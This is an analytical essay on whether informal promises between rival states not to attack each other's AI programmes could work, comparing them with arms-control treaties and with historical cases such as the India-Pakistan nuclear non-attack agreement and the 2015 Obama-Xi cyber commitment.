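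False alarms weaken restraint even when the two sides are equally vulnerable, because Arden has less to lose by attacking if it expects Borea to blame it eventually anyway. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a criminal group or a third country could also attack one. If such an event leads one side to blame the other and ends restraint for good in one round out of ten, then with s at 0.81, restraint holds only if an attack has at least a 43 per cent chance of ending it. Without false alarms, the figure is 23 per cent. When the contest has a 40 per cent chance of ending each round, restraint fails however good detection is.

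Borea could reduce this danger by ignoring a first incident or asking for an explanation before it retaliated. But Arden might then conclude that it could carry out one attack without being punished. Quick retaliation would discourage that attack, but Borea would be more likely to punish Arden for an accident, and Arden would see the punishment as the first breach.

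## How does such an understanding differ from an arms-control agreement?

A formal arms-control agreement usually limits the weapons that states may build, test or keep. A non-attack understanding would limit only what they do to each other's AI programmes. Some arms-control agreements also restrict use, such as the protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people. That protocol covers a single type of weapon, whatever the target, whereas a non-attack understanding would protect AI programmes from attack by any weapon.

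In a broader sense, the understanding would also be arms control. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), starts from enemies' shared interest in avoiding "a war that neither side wants" and in limiting its violence and the cost of preparing for it. Schelling and Halperin counted any military cooperation towards these ends as arms control, including unwritten restraint. *The Future of Arms Control* adds that such cooperation need not reduce the number of weapons.

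*Whither the Treaty?* (Ladha 2012) describes four formal and informal methods of arms control that the United States has tried: treaties, executive agreements (which are legally binding but don't need a two-thirds Senate vote), non-binding pledges and unilateral action. The table compares a typical treaty with an informal non-attack understanding.

| | Informal non-attack understanding | Formal arms-control treaty |
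|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Attacks on the other side's AI programme | Usually the production, testing or possession of weapons |
| Legal force | None of its own, though the UN Charter already forbids armed attacks | Binds the states that join |
| Ratification | None, so leaders can make the promise themselves | In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve |
| Precision | A rule simple enough for both sides to recognise | Definitions, numerical limits and often annexes |
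| Verification | Each side investigates damage to its own programme | Each side monitors the other, often with satellites and inspectors |
| Duration | As long as both sides think it worthwhile | A fixed term, or no end date |
| Exit | Either side can stop, perhaps without saying so | Usually written notice, such as the six months in the 1972 treaty on missile defences |
| Publicity | Can be secret | Governments publish at least the main text |

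An informal promise not to attack is in some ways easier to verify than a limit on weapons. Arden can check the promise mostly by examining its own data centres, whereas checking a weapons limit requires finding out what Borea is doing inside its borders. Arden needs no inspectors in Borea to learn that a cooling system has failed, though it may struggle to prove that Borea was responsible.

### Why governments avoid treaties

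Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, gives four reasons why governments may prefer an informal agreement: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid the political obstacles to ratification, to reach a deal quickly and quietly, and to keep the freedom to change or abandon it later.

The speed of reaching an agreement would matter a great deal for AI. According to Lipson's notes, the treaty limiting nuclear tests took eight years to complete. SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took seven years, and the Senate never approved it. An AI treaty that took as long would have to cover systems its negotiators could not have foreseen when they began.

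Secrecy can also make a concession possible. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union privately that it expected to remove American missiles from Turkey. Lipson thinks this was part of the bargain, though others argue that the missiles would soon have gone anyway. A public trade would have done Kennedy more political damage. Similarly, an American president might privately promise not to sabotage Chinese AI but be unwilling to defend that promise before Congress.

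Informal deals can also take account of inequalities that governments do not want to put in writing, according to a passage quoted in Koremenos (2014). China might accept in practice that the United States leads in AI, but it would probably not sign a treaty making that lead permanent.

An informal understanding is less credible than a treaty. A country that signs a treaty publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it, so if it breaks the treaty, others are less likely to accept its later promises. Guzman finds it puzzling that states often choose non-binding agreements, or leave out monitoring, when international promises are already hard to believe. Verdier identifies a related problem in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*. A government can show that it is serious by doing something difficult in advance, such as getting a treaty ratified, or by accepting a commitment that would be damaging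 to break. Avoiding those burdens is much of the appeal of informal deals. But if Borea gives up nothing and risks nothing by making a promise, Arden learns little from hearing it.

Legal force matters less than it might seem. Schachter (1977), in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, says that lawyers generally consider an agreement binding only if the parties intend it to be. Lipson, by contrast, says that international law treats virtually all commitments between states as binding. Schachter's account better fits the practice of governments that expressly avoid legal obligations. On either view, no court could force the United States or China to keep a promise about AI, and a treaty would mainly make the promise more embarrassing to break.

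Vagueness may be a more serious weakness. Lipson gives the example of the United States and Israel, which had an understanding against covert operations on each other's territory. Each still spied on the other, and it was hard to say when ordinary spying became a breach, even though they had been signing secret accords since 1951 to clarify such matters. Rivals would probably find this harder to judge, because an intruder in a training cluster could be there to spy or to prepare sabotage.

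Writing the promise down does not necessarily help. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of basic principles for relations between their countries. It was vague, and it wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet view of how the two countries should compete elsewhere in the world. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". A promise about AI could have the same fault if it used the term "superintelligence", on which Washington and Beijing already differ.

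SALT II shows that states can informally observe a precisely worded treaty. The signed text, reproduced by the National Academies, came with agreed statements and common understandings about its meaning. Although the Senate never approved it, the Reagan administration said it would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Reagan later accused the Soviet Union of violations, including testing a prohibited missile. In late 1986 the United States exceeded the treaty's limits by bringing another bomber with cruise missiles into service, saying it was responding to those violations. The detailed text gave the two governments a common standard, but they still disagreed about who had broken it.

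### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, having just finished a series of tests, and called on the United States and Britain to follow. Both countries kept testing that summer. In August, scientists from both blocs concluded in Geneva that a network of 160 to 170 land stations and some ships could monitor a ban. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, if the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. Britain made a similar offer.

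All three countries carried out more tests before the talks, and the Soviet Union set off two more explosions in early November. Eisenhower said these two explosions released the United States from its pledge, but he kept the pledge anyway. After that, none of the three held another acknowledged test until September 1961.

Nobody built the monitoring network. Each side relied on its own instruments, which could detect large explosions in the atmosphere but might be unable to distinguish a small underground one from an earthquake. The governments had also not agreed on what counted as a test. American scientists secretly carried out several dozen experiments that released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, and the US government did not consider them tests.

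The promises became weaker before they ended. Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse at the end of 1959, saying that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet leaders complained that a Western ally was testing while they were not. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, which must have taken long preparation. The United States resumed underground testing in mid-September.

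The moratorium therefore stopped tests for almost three years but not preparations for them. A non-attack understanding would have the same gap if it forbade sabotage but let each side plant hidden access in the other's data centres. Arden could keep its promise for years, then use that access to do a great deal of damage in a week.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

The Acronym Institute describes another alternative to a treaty, in which a government acts alone but expects others to reciprocate. George H. W. Bush did this on 27 September 1991, a few weeks after a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. He announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones, meant for use in battle, from surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar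 steps.

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in reply on 5 October that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Boris Yeltsin renewed and extended these pledges for Russia in January 1992. The exchange between Bush and Gorbachev took eight days, whereas the START treaty on long-range weapons, which they had signed that July, took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

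The initiatives led both countries to withdraw thousands of weapons. But they included no inspections or mandatory data exchange, and Russia never fully accounted for what it had destroyed. American officials have since accused it of failing to carry out all its pledges, and outsiders cannot settle the matter because they do not know how many warheads Russia originally had. The United States has also started developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon that Bush had removed from them. The initiatives have weakened over time, although neither government formally withdrew and there was no procedure for doing so.

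Bush's success depended on unusual circumstances. The Cold War was ending, and the American armed forces no longer much wanted the weapons he was giving up, so he had little to lose if Gorbachev did nothing. A country that feared a rival's superintelligence would find it much harder to give up its means of sabotage. The initiatives are good evidence that matching announcements can work quickly when both sides already want the result, but weaker evidence that they can restrain a government that fears its rival.

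### What a formal limit on AI would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how much more a treaty on AI development would have to control than an informal understanding would. It measures training by the number of floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs.

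| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training, with more than 10²³ operations, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed only with the approval of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

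The highest limit was already low in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about four times as many operations to train. The rule on clusters supports the training limit, because 16 H100 chips running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Breaking the limit sooner would require a larger cluster, which inspectors or spies might find.

Limits on computing alone would not be enough. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs nine times the permitted amount of computing today could fit under the limit in two years. The draft would therefore also ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

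Each country would have 120 days to move its large clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Inspectors could interview researchers, and whistleblowers would be entitled to asylum. If someone reported a secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of an official request. But the request would need the consent of every member of the agreement's executive council. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would also keep watching the other with satellites and other intelligence methods, which both would promise not to obstruct.

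A non-attack understanding would need almost none of these measures, and some of them could make an attack easier. The register would show a rival exactly where the other country's chips are, and the paper notes that gathering chips together would make them easier to disable. The paper describes this as an advantage because the draft allows sabotage as a last resort against a country that breaks the rules. A developer interested only in protection from attack would have reason to spread its chips out and keep their locations secret.

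Treaties can be more adaptable than Lipson's argument suggests. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower a training limit immediately in an emergency, and the change would last for 30 days unless either leading country vetoed it. But negotiators would first have to agree to give an official that power. Its drafters accept that no government is yet willing to sign such an agreement.

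### How much would the first violator gain?

An agreement can also fail because the first country to cheat gains too much. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies this in a model of two rivals that have agreed to limit AI development. The guarantees are proposed devices, attached to AI chips, that could report what the chips were doing or stop them from breaking agreed rules.

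In the model, each rival gets a payoff of 1 if both keep the agreement. One of them can cheat secretly, and once the other finds out, both race without limits. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- W is the payoff from winning the race.
- c is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both.
- f is the chance that the first to cheat wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing and catastrophe both have a payoff of 0, so a cheat's expected payoff is W × (1 − c) × f. The agreement is stable if this is less than 1, or equivalently if f is less than 1/(W × (1 − c)).

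Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable value for W and 10 per cent for c. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first violator has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. They argue that good monitoring could keep that chance well below 74 per cent, because a rival that noticed the cheating quickly would still be almost level when the race began.

The result is sensitive to W, the value of winning. If W is 2, a 56 per cent chance of winning makes cheating worthwhile. A cheat who is detected instantly still has about an even chance of winning, so with c at 10 per cent the agreement fails once W exceeds about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie say that W could be anywhere from 2 to 10 if states valued each extra piece of territory or wealth equally. They chose a lower figure partly because states may care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

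Fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect. With W at 1.5, cheating is never worthwhile if c is above one third, however large the cheat's lead. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/W, but its formula implies 1 − 1/W.) Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model overstates stability in some cases, because most governments would rather lose to a human rival than have AI destroy everyone.

The risks of an agreement also depend on its safeguards. If they are only used to report violations, both countries keep chips that they can switch to forbidden work at once, so the discovery of a single violation could start a very fast race. If the rules are enforced by controls built into the chips, cheating is harder, but a country that found a way round the controls would gain more because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

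The formula does not apply directly to a non-attack understanding, because the race continues whether or not anyone cheats. The danger of the race therefore gives Arden little reason to keep its promise. Arden's incentive to attack depends on how much an attack would improve its chance of winning. If Arden starts with an even chance, spoiling one training run might raise it to 52 per cent, while disabling most of Borea's chips might raise it to 80 per cent. The prospect of later retaliation, which sustains restraint in a repeated game, could outweigh the smaller gain much more easily than the larger one.

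### A step towards a treaty or a substitute for one?

An informal promise could work on its own where the victim would notice a breach and the attacker could expect to end up worse off, as with a peacetime rule against bombing data centres. It would be less reliable against covert sabotage. Governments could also use an informal promise to get through a crisis, when they have days rather than years to reach an agreement.

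An informal promise could not replace the draft treaty. If Arden only said that it would not train a superintelligence, Borea would have no good way to check, and a hidden project might give Arden a decisive lead. The larger that possible lead, the more a government would want inspectors before it trusted a promise. Informal promises also bind later governments poorly, although treaties are far from perfect at this too, since a new government can withdraw.

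It is unclear from the historical record whether informal restraint helps or delays a treaty. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had done much of the preparatory work in talks during the testing moratorium, but the treaty came only after the moratorium had collapsed and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. It did not cover underground tests, which had caused the worst disputes over inspection. The 1991 initiatives have never led to a treaty on tactical nuclear weapons. Removing so many of these weapons may have made a treaty seem less urgent, though Russia's reluctance to accept limits on the rest is at least as good an explanation.

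A non-attack understanding would be more likely to lead to a treaty if the governments tied it to talks, as Eisenhower did, and set a date to review it. They could also define terms such as "AI data centre" and "sabotage" in ways that a later treaty could reuse. The draft agreement has a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, and a promise not to attack could be part of that first stage. Rivals that felt safe from sabotage might be more willing to disclose where their chips were.

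But they might also see less need to negotiate. If Arden is negotiating because it fears attack, a promise that removes the fear could leave it content to keep building. Borea could guard against this by making its promise temporary and renewing it only while talks on limits made progress. However, each expiry date would give both sides something to prepare for, and the Soviet tests of 1961 show how much a government can prepare while still keeping its word.

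## Have earlier promises not to attack been kept?

As far as outsiders can tell, India and Pakistan have kept their 1988 promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, seem to have left each other's verification satellites alone for more than half a century. A 1996 understanding between Israel and Lebanon gave civilians some protection for a few years, despite many breaches. Promises about hacking have the worst record. China appears to have cut back its theft of American business secrets around 2015 and then resumed it, and Russia never publicly accepted the list of protected sectors that Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin in 2021.

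None of these promises concerned AI, so what they suggest about AI programmes is only by analogy.

### India and Pakistan's nuclear sites

This promise grew out of Pakistan's fear of an air raid. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and over the next few years Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would strike nuclear facilities in Mumbai if India attacked the plants near Islamabad. The fear eased in December 1985, when Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq, the two countries' leaders, said at a joint press conference that neither country would attack the other's nuclear sites.

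Turning that spoken pledge into a binding agreement took three rounds of talks. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement, but gave way because India suspected that this would lead to inspections. The two foreign secretaries signed a short text on 31 December 1988. The text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), bars each country from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in" any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other. It covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, without distinguishing between civil and military sites. It doesn't mention particular weapons, so it arguably covers hacking, though Mehmood would add a separate ban on cyberattacks to remove any doubt.

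Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its sites with their latitude and longitude, but no inspector checks compliance. The lists are secret, and only those for 1999 have become public. The coordinates in them are rounded, and for some sensitive sites they give only a nearby town. Mehmood calculates that a listed site could be anywhere in an area of up to 113 square kilometres, which is too imprecise for aiming a missile.

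He also argues that either country may leave out sites it wants to keep secret. If he is right, India did nothing wrong even if its first list was incomplete, as anonymous Pakistani sources alleged in 1992. The text gives him little support, because it requires each party to report "its nuclear installations and facilities" and makes no exceptions. But neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking this duty, perhaps because both want to be free to leave sites out.

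India and Pakistan last exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts this as the 35th consecutive exchange. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only bilateral instrument that the two countries have "unfailingly" implemented. This record is good evidence that both governments want the agreement to continue, but weaker evidence about their war plans, which, as Mehmood accepts, nobody can check from public sources.

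### The claims about May 2025

The hardest test came in May 2025, when India attacked Pakistan after terrorists killed 26 people in Kashmir. On the night of 9 May and the following morning, India struck at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase, just over a kilometre from the offices of the organisation responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Rumours spread that India had also hit Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha airbase, where Pakistan is alleged to store nuclear weapons.

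The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found minimal evidence for the rumour that India had struck a nuclear storage site. The rumour rested on false reports of a radiation leak and on video of unknown origin, including at least one clip from another conflict. The International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility, The Independent reported. Both governments denied that this strike had happened, according to Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo*.

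In August 2026, General Anil Chauhan, a former head of India's armed forces, reopened the question of whether India had hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills. The Hindustan Times' *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently* (2026) reports that India had sent drones to look for radars around Sargodha, about ten kilometres from the hills. Such a drone can circle for about two hours, and if it finds no target it comes down somewhere. "It must have come and hit one of those hills," Chauhan said. The longer quotation in India TV's *Did India hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills?* shows that he was offering a likely explanation for smoke seen in Pakistani footage. He cited no record of the impact, though headlines treated his remark as confirmation.

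Another retired Indian general, Dhruv Katoch, drew a different conclusion. In IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), he said the strike had been very accurate and suggested that it had made the United States take the crisis seriously. The known timing doesn't show whether he is right. The Stimson Center finds that new intelligence alarmed American officials before India's main strikes on the airbases. Chauhan said the drones had also gone in before those strikes, but he gave no date for a hit on the hills.

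Even if a drone did hit Kirana Hills by accident, India would probably not have broken the agreement, which forbids only actions "aimed at" causing damage. Outsiders also don't know whether Pakistan had listed the site. An Indian air marshal told reporters in May 2025 that India had not known of any nuclear installation there. Taken literally, that would mean Pakistan had left it off the list, but he may well have been joking.

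The American analyst Toby Dalton, whose criticism Mehmood discusses, thinks that deterrence, rather than their agreement, keeps India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear sites. The history elsewhere supports him. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan can each hit the other's reactors in return, and Pakistan had threatened to do so two years before either country made any promise not to attack.

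Mehmood replies that the agreement has had effects of its own. He thinks it let both countries lower the alert level of the air defences around their nuclear sites, and that commanders must now get political permission before attacking one. He infers much of this from what armed forces would sensibly do. A better-documented example is from 28 May 1998, when Pakistan, which was about to test nuclear weapons, warned India against a raid it claimed to expect. India was able to answer by publicly repeating its commitment to the agreement.

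In 1994 and 1998, India proposed extending the promise to cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused, as NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* also records. Pakistan's army is weaker than India's, so it wants to be able to threaten such targets to deter an invasion. In 1994 it said that India should first pull back troops, aircraft and long-range artillery, but India did not take up the idea. The agreement seems to have lasted partly because it doesn't require either country to give up a threat it depends on.

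### Satellites used to verify treaties

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and long-range nuclear missiles. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which include spy satellites and other remote sensors used to monitor compliance. Later nuclear treaties repeated this promise, including New START, which took effect in 2011. At least one of these treaties was in force at all times from 1972 until February 2026.

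In the early 1960s the Soviet Union complained that spying from space was illegal. It dropped the complaint in 1963, by which time it had working spy satellites of its own. For most of the decade before the 1972 clause, the Soviet Union and the United States left each other's satellites alone without any agreement to do so. The negotiators therefore wrote down a practice that both sides already found useful.

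Each country could check the promise by watching its own equipment. If a satellite stopped working, its operators would notice, though they might not know why. The 1972 treaty on missile defences set up a commission in which either government could privately raise suspected interference, deliberate or not. One false alarm came in 1975, when intense infrared light from Soviet territory dazzled American satellites and press reports suggested lasers. The Pentagon concluded that the light came from fires on gas pipelines.

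Neither country is publicly confirmed to have damaged one of the other's verification satellites, but both built weapons that could have done so. The Soviet Union repeatedly tested an interceptor in orbit, and in 1985 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile fired from an aircraft. The promise allowed building and testing such weapons because it restricted only what each side did to the other's satellites.

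The clause may have had little to do with this record. An attack on a missile-warning satellite could look like the opening of a nuclear war, and the victim could retaliate against the attacker's satellites. Each government also had some interest in letting the other count its missiles, because a rival that could do so was less likely to assume the worst. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues that the treaty commitments added further reassurance. If a warning satellite goes blind now, analysts have more reason to suspect that an attack is under way.

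New START weakened before it ended. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 it offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty's expiry, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Accepting the offer might not have saved the promise about satellites, since Russia had mentioned only the numerical limits.

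The day before the New START treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under it, as quoted in NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* adds that the ministry considered both countries free to choose their next steps. CSIS's *A New Era* notes that the duty not to interfere with verification satellites lapsed with the treaty. It also cites a 2025 US intelligence report that Russia was developing a satellite meant to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites.

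The two countries are therefore back to something like the tacit restraint of the 1960s. If their satellites stay safe for years without the clause, that will suggest that self-interest was the main reason they were safe before, but ten months is too short a time to tell.

### The 1996 understanding between Israel and Lebanon

In April 1996 Israel bombarded Lebanon for over two weeks to stop rocket attacks by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Israeli shells killed about 100 civilians sheltering at a United Nations post in the village of Qana. American and French diplomats then arranged a ceasefire based on an unsigned one-page text. It sets out what the United States "understands" Israel and Lebanon will do. This arrangement avoided a treaty between two countries that were formally at war, and spared Israel from dealing directly with Hezbollah.

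The understanding barred armed groups in Lebanon from firing into Israel, and Israel from firing at civilians or civilian targets in Lebanon. Neither side was to launch attacks from populated areas or from industrial and electrical installations. The understanding did not bar Hezbollah from attacking Israeli soldiers in the strip of southern Lebanon that Israel still occupied, or Israel from attacking Hezbollah's fighters. Both sides kept the right of self-defence, which the text did not define.

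Officials from the United States, France, Syria, Lebanon and Israel formed a monitoring group, which met at a UN base in the Lebanese border town of Naqoura. A government had to submit a complaint within 24 hours of an alleged violation. The group could make a finding only if all five members agreed, including the government accused, and it could not impose penalties. It still agreed on findings against each side.

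Violations were frequent, but for about three years none led to another campaign like the one in April 1996. In June 1999, after rockets hit northern Israel, Israeli aircraft bombed Lebanese power stations and bridges. They bombed power stations again in February 2000, after Hezbollah had killed several Israeli soldiers in the occupied strip. Israel's delegates walked out of the monitoring group that month, and the group did not recover. Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in May.

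The two sides had reached an earlier understanding in July 1993. It also protected civilians, but it was only spoken, had no monitoring group, and collapsed in the fighting of 1996. It is therefore plausible that the later written text and monitoring group helped, but other things had changed too. The deaths at Qana had damaged Israel's reputation abroad, and Syria, which had great influence in Lebanon, wanted good relations with Washington. The rule also suited both sides for a time, because they could go on fighting each other's forces without breaking it.

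The attacks on power stations are a bad precedent for AI programmes. Israel could not easily stop Hezbollah's fighters, so it punished Lebanon by hitting targets that were large, valuable and easy to find. A government that suffered a hidden attack on its AI might retaliate against a data centre or the power station beside it for the same reason, even if it was unsure who had ordered the original attack.

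### Obama, Xi and the theft of business secrets

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its companies. This was a political commitment, which each government published in its own account of the summit. It did not cover ordinary espionage, so hackers could still break into a fighter aircraft manufacturer to help their country's air force, but they were not supposed to pass its designs to a commercial competitor.

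Whether the promise had been broken therefore depended on what the thieves did with the files. The two governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for problems with those requests. They could not inspect each other's hackers. In practice, private companies that investigate break-ins and American intelligence agencies did the checking.

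FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known figures in June 2016. It had studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. These groups were actively intruding on about 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Thirteen of the groups had still broken into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan since the summit. CrowdStrike, a competitor, said it had seen an attempt to break into an American company the day after the announcement.

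FireEye's figures do not show that the promise caused the decline, because most of the fall came before it. The company dated the sharp drop to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from stealing secrets for private clients. In the weeks before the summit, American officials had signalled that they were preparing sanctions. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it found, so hackers may have caused part of the fall by becoming more careful.

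By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. The US Trade Representative reported in November that China was still supporting the theft of trade secrets by hacking. In December prosecutors charged two men with stealing from dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and senior officials said this violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation. The United States was a party to the promise and made these findings during a trade war, and no neutral body examined them. But the indictment was detailed, and several allied governments supported the accusation.

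China probably reduced a kind of theft that was easy to detect when the threat of punishment was high, moved the work to a more skilled agency, and gave less attention to the promise as relations got worse. That would still have given American companies some relief for a year or two. A pause that long could matter a good deal to an AI developer.

### Biden's list of sixteen sectors

Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's computers and demand payment, attacked American companies repeatedly in 2021. In May an attack by one gang led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest fuel pipeline on the east coast for several days. American officials believed the gang worked from Russia, but they did not accuse the Russian government of ordering the attack.

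Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of sixteen types of critical infrastructure, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack "by cyber or any other means". He asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and warned that the United States would respond if Russia broke these basic norms.

This was the weakest of the five promises, and it may not have been a promise at all. Putin agreed to talks between experts but did not publicly accept the list, which was the American government's own classification of its economy. The sixteen sectors include food and agriculture, financial services and commercial facilities, so it is difficult to think of a large business that would clearly fall outside them. The United States monitored the results by watching which organisations were attacked afterwards.

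Attacks continued. In July a Russian-speaking gang called REvil attacked as many as 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya. In September another gang attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. When the cooperative protested that it was critical infrastructure, the gang replied that the cooperative did not meet the gang's own definition. That week the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no sign that Russia was acting against such groups.

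In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested several suspected members of REvil and said it had done so at the request of the United States. The talks may have been starting to work, but Russia was also massing troops around Ukraine and may have wanted something to bargain with. It invaded six weeks later, and the cooperation ended. According to American and European governments, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on the morning of the invasion, on a network owned by Viasat, an American company. Communications is one of the sixteen sectors on Biden's list, but most of the users were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Biden's public description of the list did not make clear whether it covered an American company's equipment abroad.

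### The UN norm and Volt Typhoon

In addition to the two hacking promises, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in July 2015 on eleven broader, voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one norm, a state should not knowingly support hacking that violates international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. That December, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

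In the same month, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norm set up no body to receive complaints, and it left each country to decide which of its own infrastructure was critical. Its reference to international law also let a government argue that its actions were legal.

It is harder to judge whether China has kept to the norm. In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments described a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon. American agencies said in February 2024 that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because many of the networks held little worth spying on, the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war. China denies responsibility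 and has accused the United States of inventing the story.

The agencies did not report that the group had damaged anything. If it had not, China may have kept to the wording of the norm, which forbids damage but does not mention hidden access. The intrusions also did not break the 2015 promise to Obama, since the hackers were apparently not after business secrets. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed similar code in Russia's power grid, which makes it awkward for American critics to object.

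Rivals have found it easier to promise not to use hidden access to each other's systems than to give it up. A non-attack understanding worded like the UN norm would not stop them from preparing attacks, just as the nuclear test moratorium did not stop preparations for tests. A government that found a rival had hidden access to its data centres might decide that the promise had never been serious.

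### Features that went with restraint

| Promise | Form | How the parties checked it | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan would not attack each other's nuclear sites (spoken 1985, signed 1988) | Binding agreement | Secret lists each January and no inspections | No confirmed deliberate attack; one possible accidental hit in 2025 | Fear of retaliation and radiation |
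| The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, would not interfere with verification satellites (1972 to 2026) | Clause in a series of treaties | Each watched its own satellites and could complain in a commission | No confirmed damage, though both built weapons that could cause it | Fear of nuclear war; each gained from being watched |
| Israel and armed groups in Lebanon would spare civilians (1996) | Unsigned text | Five-country monitoring group | Frequent breaches but no comparable campaign for about three years; collapsed in 2000 | Syrian and American pressure; both sides could still fight soldiers |
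| The United States and China would not steal business secrets by hacking (2015) | Political commitment | Intelligence agencies, private companies and ministerial talks | Fewer known break-ins, then American findings of violation by 2018 | Threat of sanctions, Chinese military reform, better concealment |
| Russia would treat sixteen American sectors as off limits (2021) | American demand that Russia did not publicly accept | Talks between experts | Attacks continued; some arrests; talks ended after the invasion of Ukraine | Criminals carried out many of the attacks; the arrests may have been a bargaining move |

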